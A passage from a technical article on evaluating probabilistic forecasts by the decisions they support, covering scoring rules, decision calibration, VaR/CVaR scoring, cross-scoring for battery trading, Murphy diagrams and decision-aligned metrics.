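To see why, let $a_h$ be the amount the owner commits to buy in hour $h$, with sales counted as negative. A battery that starts and ends the day empty, without losses, sells exactly what it bought, so the amounts $a_h$ add up to zero. If every price rises by $Z$, the profit becomes

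$$-\sum_h a_h(P_h+Z)=-\sum_h a_hP_h-Z\sum_h a_h=-\sum_h a_hP_h.$$

The shift cancels out of the owner's profit, regardless of its distribution or the owner's attitude to risk. A forecast that is €500 too high in every hour is therefore as useful to this owner as a correct one. With storage losses, the shift no longer cancels completely, because the owner buys more energy than they sell. At the 5% losses above, a €50 price rise in every hour reduces the profit per megawatt-hour of capacity by about €5.

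Users who trade other combinations can fill the gap. According to the *Cramér–Wold theorem*, the distributions of all linear combinations $w_1X_1+\dots+w_HX_H$ together determine the joint distribution of $X_1,\dots,X_H$. The proof uses the *characteristic function*,

$$\varphi(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,i(w_1X_1+\dots+w_HX_H)}\big],$$

where $i$ is the imaginary unit. Its value at any $w$ depends only on the distribution of that one combination. And the whole function determines the joint distribution, as Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, point out in listing the ways to report a forecast. Two forecasts that agree on every combination therefore have the same characteristic function and must be identical.

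The weights in each of the battery's combinations add up to zero, so the combinations don't test the general price level. An evaluator could test it by adding a consumer, who buys in every hour, or a solar producer, who only sells. But a few more users would still leave most combinations untested, and a user who looks at one risk measure tests only one feature of each combination's distribution.

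### How well scores detect wrong dependence

Replacing the decision with a score for all outcomes at once looks like an easy remedy, but such scores can also be weak on dependence. Besides the energy score, forecasters often use two others. The *variogram score* compares the differences between pairs of outcomes with the differences the forecast expects:

$$S_{\text{var}}(P,\mathbf y)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\big)^2,$$

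where $p$ is usually 0.5, 1 or 2. The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* uses only the forecast's mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$S_{\text{DS}}(P,\mathbf y)=\log\det\Sigma+(\mathbf y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf y-\mu).$$

Both are proper but not strictly proper. For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. The table shows these scores for the three forecasts with equal spreads, again with forecast 1 as the truth.

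| Expected score | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average of the two hours | 11.28 | 13.11 | 11.57 |
| Energy score | 17.43 | 20.06 | 17.95 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 13.70 | 14.50 | 14.60 |
| Variogram score | Same for all three | Same for all three | Same for all three |

Like the loss-free battery, the variogram score depends only on price differences, so it cannot detect a shift common to all prices. The CRPS does better here, even though it assesses only the marginals, because the forecasts' marginals also differ.

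Doubts about the energy score go back to 2013, when Pinson and Tastu tested it on pairs of normally distributed outcomes. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) reports that in that study's worst case, when a forecaster mistook perfect correlation for none, the score rose by only 7%. Pinson and Tastu concluded that the score detects errors in the mean but is less sensitive to errors in variance and especially correlation. Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 partly in response.

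Ziel and Berk repeated the experiment and found the same small changes. With a true correlation of −0.8 and a forecast of 0.3, the energy score rose by about 5%, the variogram score with $p=1$ by 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by 175%. But they argue that percentages are the wrong measure of discriminatory power. For the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the percentage depends on the units of measurement. Its expected value here rises from about 0.98 to 2.63. Measuring both outcomes in units a hundred times smaller, such as cents instead of euros, would add 18.4 to each figure, and the same error would then raise the score by only 9%.

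The size of the difference matters only relative to its variation from one occasion to the next, so Ziel and Berk used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error. With 512 forecasts and a true correlation of zero, they looked for the errors that gave a test statistic of about 4 or more, which is strong evidence of a difference.

| Score | Forecast correlations with a test statistic of about 4 or more |
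|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below, 0.4 or above |
| Energy | −0.5 or below, 0.4 or above |
| Variogram, $p=1$ | −0.5 or below, 0.6 or above |

By this measure, the energy score is almost as powerful as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which has an advantage here because the outcomes are normally distributed. Ziel and Berk also tested a new score that multiplies a score for the marginals by one for the dependence. In the earlier case, this new score rose by 12%, more than twice as much as the energy score, but its test statistics were lower.

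Alexander and colleagues reached a different ranking with more realistic data. They used daily commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates from 1991 to 2018, with eight series in each set. They fitted eight forecasting models and treated each in turn as the truth. They then simulated the next day's values from that model and checked how well the scores distinguished it from the other seven. The variogram score with $p=0.5$ did best overall, ahead of the energy score and the variogram scores with $p=1$ and $p=2$.

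The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ziel and Berk did not test $p=0.5$, and the forecasts in their first experiment differed only in one correlation, whereas the models Alexander and colleagues compared also differed in their marginals. Some of Alexander and colleagues' evidence is again a relative change in score, which is open to Ziel and Berk's objection. Neither study supports relying on the variogram score alone. Alexander and colleagues warn that it misses any bias common to all outcomes, and they recommend using several proper scores.

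### Three models with identical marginals

Hirsch and Ziel built three forecasts of the 24 hourly prices in the German day-ahead market that differ only in how they model the dependence between hours, and tested them on actual prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. The first treats the hours as independent, the second uses one set of correlations estimated from past data, and the third uses a separate set for each day of the week. All three have exactly the same marginals because Hirsch and Ziel gave each model the same simulated prices for every hour and changed only how they combined them into days.

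| Dependence between hours | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.77 | 65.0 | 3.27 | 150.6 |
| One set of correlations | 10.77 | 62.7 | 2.60 | 116.3 |
| A set for each weekday | 10.77 | 62.7 | 2.59 | 116.6 |

The CRPS cannot distinguish the models, but both models with correlations do better than the one without on all three multivariate scores. The gap in the energy score is small, about 3.5%, which Hirsch and Ziel see as a possible sign that this score is less sensitive to dependence. Ziel and Berk's argument implies that the percentage alone cannot show whether it is. Using separate correlations for each weekday instead of a single set gives slightly better energy and variogram scores but a slightly worse Dawid–Sebastiani score.

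A battery owner who maximises expected profit would make the same trades with all three models, because they forecast the same mean prices. Hirsch and Ziel find that dependence matters more for owners who are more averse to risk and for batteries that take longer to charge.

An evaluator can use the same reordering to check a particular decision before collecting any outcomes. The evaluator takes a few thousand simulated days and shuffles the prices for each hour separately among the days, which removes the dependence between hours and leaves every marginal unchanged. The evaluator then makes a second version by sorting each hour's prices from low to high, so that all hours rise and fall together. If the user's best action is the same with the original, shuffled and sorted days, a better model of dependence probably cannot improve the decision. Some other pattern of dependence might still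 change the action, so the check is not a proof.

If dependence does matter, the evaluator can score the feature that the decision uses. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) prove that a proper score remains proper when the evaluator first applies the same transformation to the forecast and the outcome. The transformation could compute the day's highest price, the total demand over several hours, or the spread between two hours chosen in advance. The CRPS then measures how well the forecast predicts that number, in units the user understands.

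A transformation can also target a difference that other evaluations are known to miss. In the example with equal spreads, the average of the two prices captures the common shift, which neither the battery nor the variogram score detects. If forecast 1 is true, the expected CRPS for this average is €9.77 for forecast 1, €12.00 for forecast 2 and €10.32 for forecast 3.

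## Checking whether a forecast predicts its own payoff

Two forecasts that lead to the same decisions can still predict different payoffs. With either forecaster A or D, the warehouse owner leaves the flood barrier in storage, at an average cost of €15,000 a year. But A predicted a cost of €8,000 and D a cost of €1,000, so an owner who sets money aside for flood damage will be less well prepared with D. Comparing predicted with actual costs can therefore distinguish forecasts that have the same decision value.

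### The cost gap

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call a forecast *decision calibrated* if its predicted losses match the actual losses on average. The condition applies to a set of loss functions and a set of decision rules, where a rule $\delta$ is any fixed way of turning a forecast into an action. Let $P$ be the forecast on a given occasion and $Q$ the true distribution. For every loss $\ell$ and rule $\delta$ in the sets, the averages over all occasions must satisfy

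$$\text{average of }\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P}[\ell(\delta(P),Y)]=\text{average of }\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[\ell(\delta(P),Y)].$$

A user can calculate the left side before any outcome is known, so if the condition holds, they know the average loss to expect from their decisions. The condition also guarantees that no other rule in the set has a lower average loss than taking the best action. Any other rule's actual loss equals its predicted loss, which is at least the best action's predicted loss, and the best action's predicted loss equals its actual loss.

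Raeth and Ludwig check this condition for one case, the user's own loss when taking the best action. Their *cost gap* is the absolute difference between the average predicted loss and the average observed loss.

| Forecaster | Flood probability | Predicted cost | Actual average cost | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| B | 0.40 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | 15 | 14 |

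B has no gap, although its probability is the furthest from the true 0.15. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $q$, the predicted cost of action $a$ minus its actual cost is

$$(p-q)\,[\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)].$$

The bracket is the extra cost of a flood once the owner has decided whether to put up the barrier. It is 100 if the barrier is in storage and 0 if it is up, so every forecast above 0.1 has a gap of zero. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "blind spots" for forecasts at which the loss does not depend on the outcome. The Brier score has only one, at 0.5, where the penalty is 0.25 for either outcome.

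B's error would show up if the barrier leaked. If each flood then did 20 of damage behind it, B would predict a cost of 18, but the owner would pay 13 on average, a gap of 5.

### Errors that cancel

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of 0.15 every year also has a gap of zero. So does one who correctly separates dangerous years from safe ones, even though that separation cut the owner's average cost from 10 to 4 in the earlier example. The gap therefore has to be read together with the decision value, and Raeth and Ludwig ask for both a small gap and a low observed cost.

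Even errors that lead to worse decisions can cancel when costs are averaged. Suppose the flood probability is 0.26 in one spring out of four and 0.01 in the others, but a forecaster gives 0.02 in the dangerous springs and 0.09 in the safe ones. The owner never puts up the barrier. The predicted and actual costs both average 7.25, so the gap is zero. With the true probabilities, the owner would put up the barrier in the dangerous springs and pay 3.25 on average.

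Grouping the springs by forecast reveals the mistake, because the springs with a predicted cost of 2 actually cost 26. Grouping them by action would not reveal it, since the action is always the same, but it does reveal the error in B. In the years when B's owner puts up the barrier, the average forecast is 40% and floods come in 15% of them. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a fixed decision rule, the largest gap between predicted and actual loss that any loss function of a given size could produce depends only on the average forecast errors within each action.

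They use the same errors to correct forecasts. Their algorithm finds the decision rule with the largest errors, shifts the forecasts in each action group by the group's average error, and repeats the search. For A, B and D, a single shift turns all three forecasts into 0.15. They tested the method on a model that assigns images of skin lesions to seven categories, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's losses were generally much larger than predicted. Afterwards they almost matched the predictions, although in a related test with random loss functions the decisions improved only slightly. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even when every decision has just two actions.

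An evaluator who does not know which groups to examine can train a second model to predict the user's losses from information available beforehand. Gollakota and colleagues prove, for yes-or-no events, that if this model predicts the losses with a smaller squared error than the forecast itself does, the forecast is miscalibrated on some identifiable group of occasions. In the reversed example, the second model would soon predict high losses for springs that follow low forecasts. They suggest repeating the check with several strictly proper scores that have different blind spots.

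Raeth and Ludwig also worry about cancellation, so in their experiments they take the absolute difference between predicted and observed cost for each forecast and then average. This can favor the worse forecast. A's difference is 8 in a dry spring and 92 in a flood, which averages 20.6, while D, the worse forecast, has differences of 1 and 99, which average 15.7. With the barrier in storage, the difference equals $100\,|p-y|$, a multiple of the improper absolute-difference score. If the true probability were 0.05, forecasting 0.05 would give an average difference of 9.5, and forecasting 0.01 would reduce it to 5.9. It is safer to average costs within groups of similar forecasts before taking the difference, but the groups must be large. Over twenty springs, the standard error of A's average cost is about 8, which is more than the gap between its predicted and observed average costs.

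Some errors do not cancel even if the forecast is unbiased for every action. Suppose two trades are each worth €30, and the forecast for each is €10 too high or €10 too low, independently and with equal probability. The owner picks the trade with the higher forecast. At least one forecast is too high three times out of four, so its predicted profit averages €35, while its actual profit is €30. This excess tends to grow with the number of trades to choose from, and a day-ahead battery has 276.

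### Scoring the action and its predicted loss together

The cost gap can be used to check a forecast but not to rank forecasts, because a forecaster can guarantee a gap of zero by announcing a flood every year. Scoring the predicted loss by itself usually doesn't work either. According to *The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023), for most predicted losses of interest, no score rewards the correct value unless the action is known.

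A score can therefore cover both. In the form given by *Isotonic regression for functionals of elicitation complexity greater than one* (2021), the score for taking action $a$ and predicting a loss of $r$ is

$$S(a,r,y)=h(r)\,[\ell(a,y)-r]+H(r),$$

where $H$ has derivative $h$. It works if $h$ is positive and decreasing. Because $h(r)$ is positive, an action with a lower expected loss always improves the score, whatever $r$ is. And if the chosen action has expected loss $m$, the slope of the expected score in $r$ is $h'(r)(m-r)$, which is negative below $m$ and positive above it, so the best prediction is $r=m$.

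For the flood barrier, where predicted costs are positive, $h(r)=1/r$ gives the score $\ln r+\ell/r-1$, with expected values of 2.30 for B, 2.95 for A and 14.00 for D. The score separates A from D without rewarding needless alarms. If the true probability were 0.05, an honest forecaster would have an expected score of 1.61, compared with 2.30 for one who announced a flood. But B still ties with a forecaster who reports the true 0.15, because both lead to the same action and predict the same cost.

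### Value at risk and CVaR

For a risk-averse battery owner, the predicted value is often a CVaR. The *value at risk* (VaR) for the worst quarter of cases is the level that profits fall below a quarter of the time. In the earlier example of three forecasts with the same price spread, the CVaR is €14.6 and the VaR is €26.5.

VaR is a quantile, so the quantile score can evaluate it. No score gives the true CVaR the best expected score for every distribution, and *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) credits the proof to Gneiting. Suppose one trade earns nothing for certain, and another loses €10 with probability 0.2 and earns €40 otherwise. CVaR for the worst quarter of outcomes is zero for both trades, so such a score would make zero the best report for each. Expected scores are linear in the distribution, so zero would also be the best report for an equal mixture of the two.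 But the mixture loses €10 with probability 0.1 and earns nothing with probability 0.5, so its CVaR is −€4.

The joint score provides a way out, because CVaR is itself the predicted value of a decision. Let $\alpha$ be the worst share of cases, here 0.25, and let the user choose a number $v$ with loss

$$\ell(v,y)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(v-y,0)-v.$$

The best choice of $v$ is VaR, and the predicted loss is CVaR with its sign reversed. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR can be scored together, provided that the distributions have finite means and unique quantiles. Hirsch and Ziel use a version from Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*. If $v$ is the predicted VaR, $c$ the predicted CVaR and $y$ the profit, it is

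$$S(v,c,y)=(\mathbf{1}\{y\le v\}-\alpha)(v-y)+g(c)\Big[c-v+\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(v-y,0)\Big]-\ln(1+e^{c}),$$

with $g(c)=1/(1+e^{-c})$. The first term is the quantile score for VaR, and the rest has the form of the joint score above.

The units matter in this version. If the true CVaR is €20 and VaR is correct, predicting a CVaR of €40 raises the expected score by only about two billionths, because $g$ is almost exactly 1 at both values. The score is then practically a quantile score. Measuring profits in hundreds of euros would raise the difference to about 0.005. An evaluator should therefore choose units in which typical profits are close to 1.

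A simpler check is to count *exceedances*, the days on which the profit fell below the predicted VaR. If VaR marks off the worst quarter of outcomes, about 25% of days should be exceedances. (Hirsch and Ziel label this case 0.75, after the share of days above VaR.) Days without a trade can distort the count, because the profit and the predicted VaR are both zero and never produce an exceedance. If a correct forecast keeps the owner out of the market half the time, the rate over all days will be 12.5%, and the owner may appear too cautious. It is better to count only the days with trades.

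Counting exceedances also leaves out how far profits fell below VaR, which CVaR measures. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) comes closer to testing CVaR by counting exceedances at several levels, since CVaR is an average of the VaRs across the worst share of cases.

A forecast can pass all these counts and still contain little information. Fissler and colleagues simulated returns made up of a part known in advance and unpredictable noise. A simple model that left out the known part gave the correct overall distribution every day and tended to pass the traditional tests. They explain that such tests check a forecast only against the information it uses. Comparing the simple model's joint score with that of a better-informed model shows the difference.

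### Letting every model predict the same payoff

Joint scores are hard to compare when the forecasts lead to different trades. One model may have to predict the profit on a volatile evening trade while another predicts the profit on a safe morning trade, so the second may score better only because its trade's profit is easier to predict.

Hirsch and Ziel's *cross-scoring* solves this by holding the trade fixed. Each day, one model chooses its best action. Every model, including that one, then forecasts the profit from that action using its own simulated prices, and the evaluator scores these forecasts against the actual profit. The evaluator repeats this for each model's choices. A Diebold–Mariano test then shows whether another model predicted the profit significantly better than the model that chose the action. If so, Hirsch and Ziel take this as a sign that the owner should not trust the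 decision.

The flood forecasters show what this adds to the cost gap:

| Fixed action | Who chooses it | A predicts | B predicts | D predicts | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the barrier in storage | A and D | 8 | 40 | 1 | 15 |
| Put up the barrier | B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

B's own cost gap could not reveal its error, but the error appears when B has to predict the cost of an action other than its own. D also does badly, since A predicts the cost of D's action better than D does. But A scores best on its own action, which is the wrong one. Hirsch and Ziel regard the best score on one's own action as a good sign that the decision is sound, but here it shows only that the other forecasts predicted the action's cost even less accurately.

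Cross-scoring can also reject a forecast that leads to the best decision. Of the three battery forecasts at the start of the discussion of ties, forecasts 1 and 3 both led the owner to buy at 03:00 and sell at 19:00, but they predicted profits of €40 and €80 respectively. If forecast 1 is right, cross-scoring will reject forecast 3 even though its trade is the best available. This separates two forecasts with equal decision value by detecting a bad profit estimate. That error matters if the owner budgets with the estimate or compares the trade with other uses of the battery.

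Hirsch and Ziel state that the test's main limit is that it checks a model's forecasts only in the hours when the chosen action trades, although prices in the other hours also determine whether the choice was right. Suppose forecast 1 is correct about 03:00 and 19:00, but the price at 13:00 turns out to be €5 instead of €40. The forecast predicts its own profit of €40 exactly, but the owner misses a trade worth €55. If no other model buys at 13:00, cross-scoring will not reveal the error.

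An evaluator can also check trades that no model chose. If the battery is too small to move prices, past prices are enough to calculate what any trade would have earned. For buying at 13:00 and selling at 19:00, forecast 1 would have predicted a profit of €20 instead of €55. If the battery has no storage losses, even checking all 276 trades would not reveal an error common to every hour.

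## Scoring for many users at once

A company that may replace its battery cannot rely on a decision score calculated for the current one, and a weather service does not know what decisions most of its users face. In either case, an evaluator can average the decision score over a family of decisions. For yes-or-no events, the Brier and logarithmic scores are averages of this kind.

### Averaging over cost-loss ratios

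Suppose a user loses $c$ after a false alarm, $1-c$ after a miss and nothing otherwise, with $c$ between 0 and 1. If the forecast probability is $p$, acting has an expected loss of $c(1-p)$ and doing nothing has one of $(1-c)p$, so the user acts when $p$ exceeds $c$. This is the cost-loss problem in different units. Compared with a user who has perfect forecasts, a false alarm costs $C$ and a miss costs $L-C$. Dividing both by $L$ gives $c$ and $1-c$, where $c=C/L$. The decision score is

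$$S_c(p,y)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>c,\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le c,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Now give each value of $c$ a weight $w(c)$ and add up the scores. If the event does not occur, the users who lose are those with $c$ below $p$, because they acted. If it does occur, the users who lose are those with $c$ at or above $p$. The total is therefore

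$$S(p,0)=\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(p,1)=\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

With a weight of 2 on every $c$, these integrals are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, the two cases of the Brier score. With $w(c)=1/(c(1-c))$, they are $-\log(1-p)$ and $-\log p$, the two cases of the logarithmic score.

Savage described all proper scores for yes-or-no events in 1971, and Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild technical conditions, each of them is a weighted total of this kind. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. If $G(p)$ is the predicted loss at forecast probability $p$, then the weight is $w(c)=-G''(c)$, which is large where the plot of $G$ bends sharply. For the Brier score, $G(p)=p(1-p)$ bends equally everywhere, so the weight is constant. For the flood barrier, the plot bends only at 0.1, so all the weight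 lies there.

If the true probability is $q$, only users with $c$ between $p$ and $q$ choose wrongly, and each of them has a regret of $|q-c|$. The expected score of a false forecast therefore exceeds that of the true one by

$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)}|q-c|\,w(c)\,dc.$$

This is positive for every $p\ne q$ as long as every interval of $c$ has some weight. The average is then strictly proper, even though no individual decision's score is. A finite list of users is not enough, because some different forecasts would lead all of them to the same choices. For example, nine users with thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would each make the same choice whether the forecast was 0.11 or 0.19.

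### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator who does not want to choose weights can plot each forecast's average $S_c$ against $c$. Ehm and colleagues named this plot the *Murphy diagram*, after Allan Murphy. The table gives points on the curves for the three flood forecasters when the true probability is 0.15.

| $c$ | A (0.08) | B (0.40) | D (0.01) | True probability (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
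| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.135 | 0.085 |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

The warehouse owner is the user with $c=0.1$. Multiplying the scores in that row by the loss of 100 gives 13.5 for A and 8.5 for B. These are the earlier costs of 15 and 10, each minus the 1.5 that the owner would pay even with perfect forecasts.

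B does better than A for users with $c$ between 0.08 and 0.15, and A does better for those between 0.15 and 0.40. All other users make the same choice with either forecast. With a weight of 2, B's advantage in the first range amounts to $0.07^2=0.0049$ of Brier score and A's advantage in the second to $0.25^2=0.0625$, so A's Brier score is better by 0.0576.

The diagram also shows why the Brier score ranks B last and the logarithmic score ranks D last. D misleads users with $c$ between 0.01 and 0.15. The logarithmic score gives a weight of 51 to a user at 0.02 and less than 5 to a user at 0.30, while the Brier score gives both a weight of 2. A's curve is never above D's, so no choice of weights can put D ahead of A. Some weights do put B ahead of both. B has no regret if all the weight lies below 0.125, and most of the real cost-loss ratios that Richardson cites are at or below that value.

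Curves for real forecasts cross too. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) compares automated thunderstorm forecasts for Australia's tropical waters in the summer of 2022–23 with versions edited by hand by meteorologists at the Bureau of Meteorology. The edited forecasts for the following day were worse than the automated ones for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%, and better or about equal for everyone else. The meteorologists had regularly capped the probability just below 30% to match a separate outlook that described storms as "possible" rather than "likely". The cap helped users with thresholds of 30% or more avoid false alarms, but it hurt users with thresholds just below 30%. A single average score would have hidden that harm.

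Averaging over thresholds does not help if the score at each threshold is improper. Some meteorologists average the *critical success index*, which is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Loveday and colleagues simulated one forecaster who reported the true probabilities and another who doubled them. In all six simulations, the honest forecaster had the better Brier score, but the exaggerator had the better average index. In the simulations where no true probability exceeded 0.5, the honest forecaster never forecast the event at thresholds above 0.5 and so scored zero there, while the exaggerator scored some hits.

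### From events to quantities

The same approach works for a forecast of an average. Ehm and colleagues consider an investor who can pay $\theta$ for an uncertain future revenue $y$ and does so if the forecast average is above $\theta$. An investor who chooses wrongly loses $|y-\theta|$ compared with someone who knew $y$. Adding up these losses over all prices $\theta$, each with a weight of 2, gives the squared error of the forecast.

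For a whole distribution, users can differ both in the event they care about and in their cost-loss ratio. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, and each Brier score is itself an average over cost-loss ratios. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, reverses the order of the two averages to obtain the CRPS as an average over quantile decisions:

$$\text{CRPS}(P,y)=2\int_0^1 \text{QS}_\alpha(q_\alpha,y)\,d\alpha.$$

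Here $q_\alpha$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$, and $\text{QS}_\alpha$ is the quantile score, which is the newspaper vendor's loss divided by $L$. The CRPS is therefore twice the average of this scaled loss across vendors at all possible quantile levels.

The earlier newspaper forecast gives a probability of 0.3 each to 20, 30 and 40 customers, and 0.1 to 50. Suppose vendors with different costs use this forecast and only 20 customers come.

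| Vendor's quantile level | Copies ordered | Unsold copies | Contribution to the CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 30 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.3 |

The total is 6.6 copies. Adding up Brier scores over demand thresholds gives the same number: 4.9 from thresholds between 20 and 30, 1.6 from 30 to 40, and 0.1 from 40 to 50.

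An evaluator can change the weights in either version. Weighting the thresholds gives the threshold-weighted CRPS, which suits users who care about particular outcomes, such as a hospital preparing for temperatures above 35°C. Weighting the quantile levels suits users with particular costs, such as vendors for whom a missed sale is much worse than an unsold copy. Jordan points out that a single weight can depend on both. These scores are all proper, but leaving out some thresholds lets different forecasts tie again. If the hospital's score has no weight below 35°C, two forecasts that differ only in how they divide probability among cooler temperatures always get the same score.

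### Why joint distributions are harder

For a yes-or-no event, one number describes each decision in the family, but nothing as simple exists for events with more outcomes. A forecast for a yes-or-no event is a point on a line, and any plot of predicted loss over that line can be built from plots with a single bend. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle, and the predicted loss is a surface over it that can have creases in any direction and corners where several creases meet. Jordan cites results by Johansen and Bronshtein showing that surfaces that cannot be split into simpler ones can approximate any other surface of this kind as closely as one likes. A complete list of basic scores would therefore be almost as varied as the proper scores themselves.

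*U-Calibration* proves that with four or more outcomes, no family described by a finite number of parameters generates every proper score. Two yes-or-no events, such as floods on two rivers, together have four outcomes.

The evaluator can still choose a family that makes sense for the application. One example is already hidden in the energy score. Let $w$ be a list of weights of length 1, and consider the combination $w\cdot\mathbf{X}$, such as a spread or a sum of prices. For any vector $z$, the average of $|w\cdot z|$ over all directions of $w$ is proportional to $\|z\|$, since it grows with the length of $z$ and cannot depend on its direction. Applying this to both terms of the energy score with $\beta=1$ gives

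$$S_{\text{energy}}(P,\mathbf{y})=k\times\text{average over } w \text{ of CRPS for } w\cdot\mathbf{X},$$

where $k$ depends only on the number of outcomes and is $\pi/2$ for two. The energy score therefore treats every linear combination as equally important. An evaluator who knows that users mostly trade spreads can give those directions more weight. As long as every range of directions keeps some weight, the score remains strictly proper for distributions with finite averages, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

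A company with a few specific assets can average their decision scores. An equal average over loss-free one-hour and two-hour batteries would distinguish the scrambled price forecast from the truth, because the two tie only on the one-hour battery. The flat forecast would still go undetected because it ties with the truth on both. Each added asset can reveal more errors, but some ties will always remain if the list of assets is finite and the possible trades are finite too.

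### Which metrics agree with which users

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, turn the question round. They take metrics that machine-learning researchers already use and ask whether each is equivalent to an average over some family of decisions. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be a list of forecasts, $\mathbf{y}$ the list of outcomes, and $\ell_\theta(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{y})$ the loss of a user of type $\theta$ who acts on the forecasts. A metric $M$ is *decision-aligned* with the family if there are non-negative weights $\pi(\theta)$ such that, for any outcomes,

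$$h_{\mathbf{y}}\big(M(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{y})\big)=\int \ell_\theta(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{y})\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta\quad\text{for all }\mathbf{f},$$

where $h_{\mathbf{y}}$ is a strictly increasing function. In other words, the metric must rank any two lists of forecasts exactly as the weighted loss does, including ties. This is a demand on every data set, whereas propriety concerns only long-run averages.

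They examine three families of decisions. The first consists of the yes-or-no decisions above. The second is *selective prediction*, in which the user either relies on the forecast mean and incurs its squared error as a loss, or passes the case to an expert and incurs a fixed loss $\lambda$. Relying on the forecast is best when its variance is at most $\lambda$. The third is *top-k selection*, in which the user picks the $k$ most promising cases from a larger pool, as a recommender system does.

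| Metric | Yes-or-no decisions | Selective prediction | Top-k selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | Aligned, weight $1/(c(1-c))$ | Only if variances and $\lambda$ stay above a positive minimum | Not aligned |
| Brier score | Aligned, weight 2 | Does not apply | Not aligned |
| Accuracy | Aligned, all weight at $c=0.5$ | Does not apply | Only if the user picks every case |
| Mean squared error | Does not apply | Only if the user never asks the expert | Not aligned |
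| Calibration errors | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Measures of how well uncertainty identifies errors | Not aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |

Calibration errors compare forecast probabilities with observed frequencies within groups of similar forecasts. In the first two families, a user's losses add up case by case, so changing one forecast has the same effect on the total loss whatever the other forecasts are. Calibration errors fail for these families because the effect of changing one forecast depends on which others are in its group. The Brier score fails for top-k selection because halving every probability usually changes the score but leaves the user's picks unchanged.

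Schneider and colleagues propose first choosing a family of decisions and plausible weights, then using the resulting average as the metric, which they call a *prior-weighted utility metric*. Any such metric is proper. It need not be strictly proper even if every decision in the family has a unique best action, although they say that condition is sufficient. Different forecasts can share the same best action, as forecasts with the same mean do under squared error.

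In their main experiments, they ranked ten classification models and ten regression models on five data sets each, and compared each metric's ranking with the ranking by users' results. Their own metrics agreed best, as expected, since each averaged over the same kind of decision it was meant to predict. Their case study of a wind farm that sells its output a day ahead and pays for deviations is a better test, because its payoffs differ from those built into the metrics. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between each metric's ranking of the models and the ranking by payoff.

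| Metric | Median $\tau$ | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second prior-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new metrics have the highest medians, but a $\tau$ of 0.16 means they rank only about 58% of model pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and both ranges include zero. The results are clearer evidence that the standard metrics are poor guides for this wind farm than that the new ones are good. Schneider and colleagues report more reliable agreement in two other case studies, on credit approval and peer-to-peer lending.

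### Learning a score for a known task

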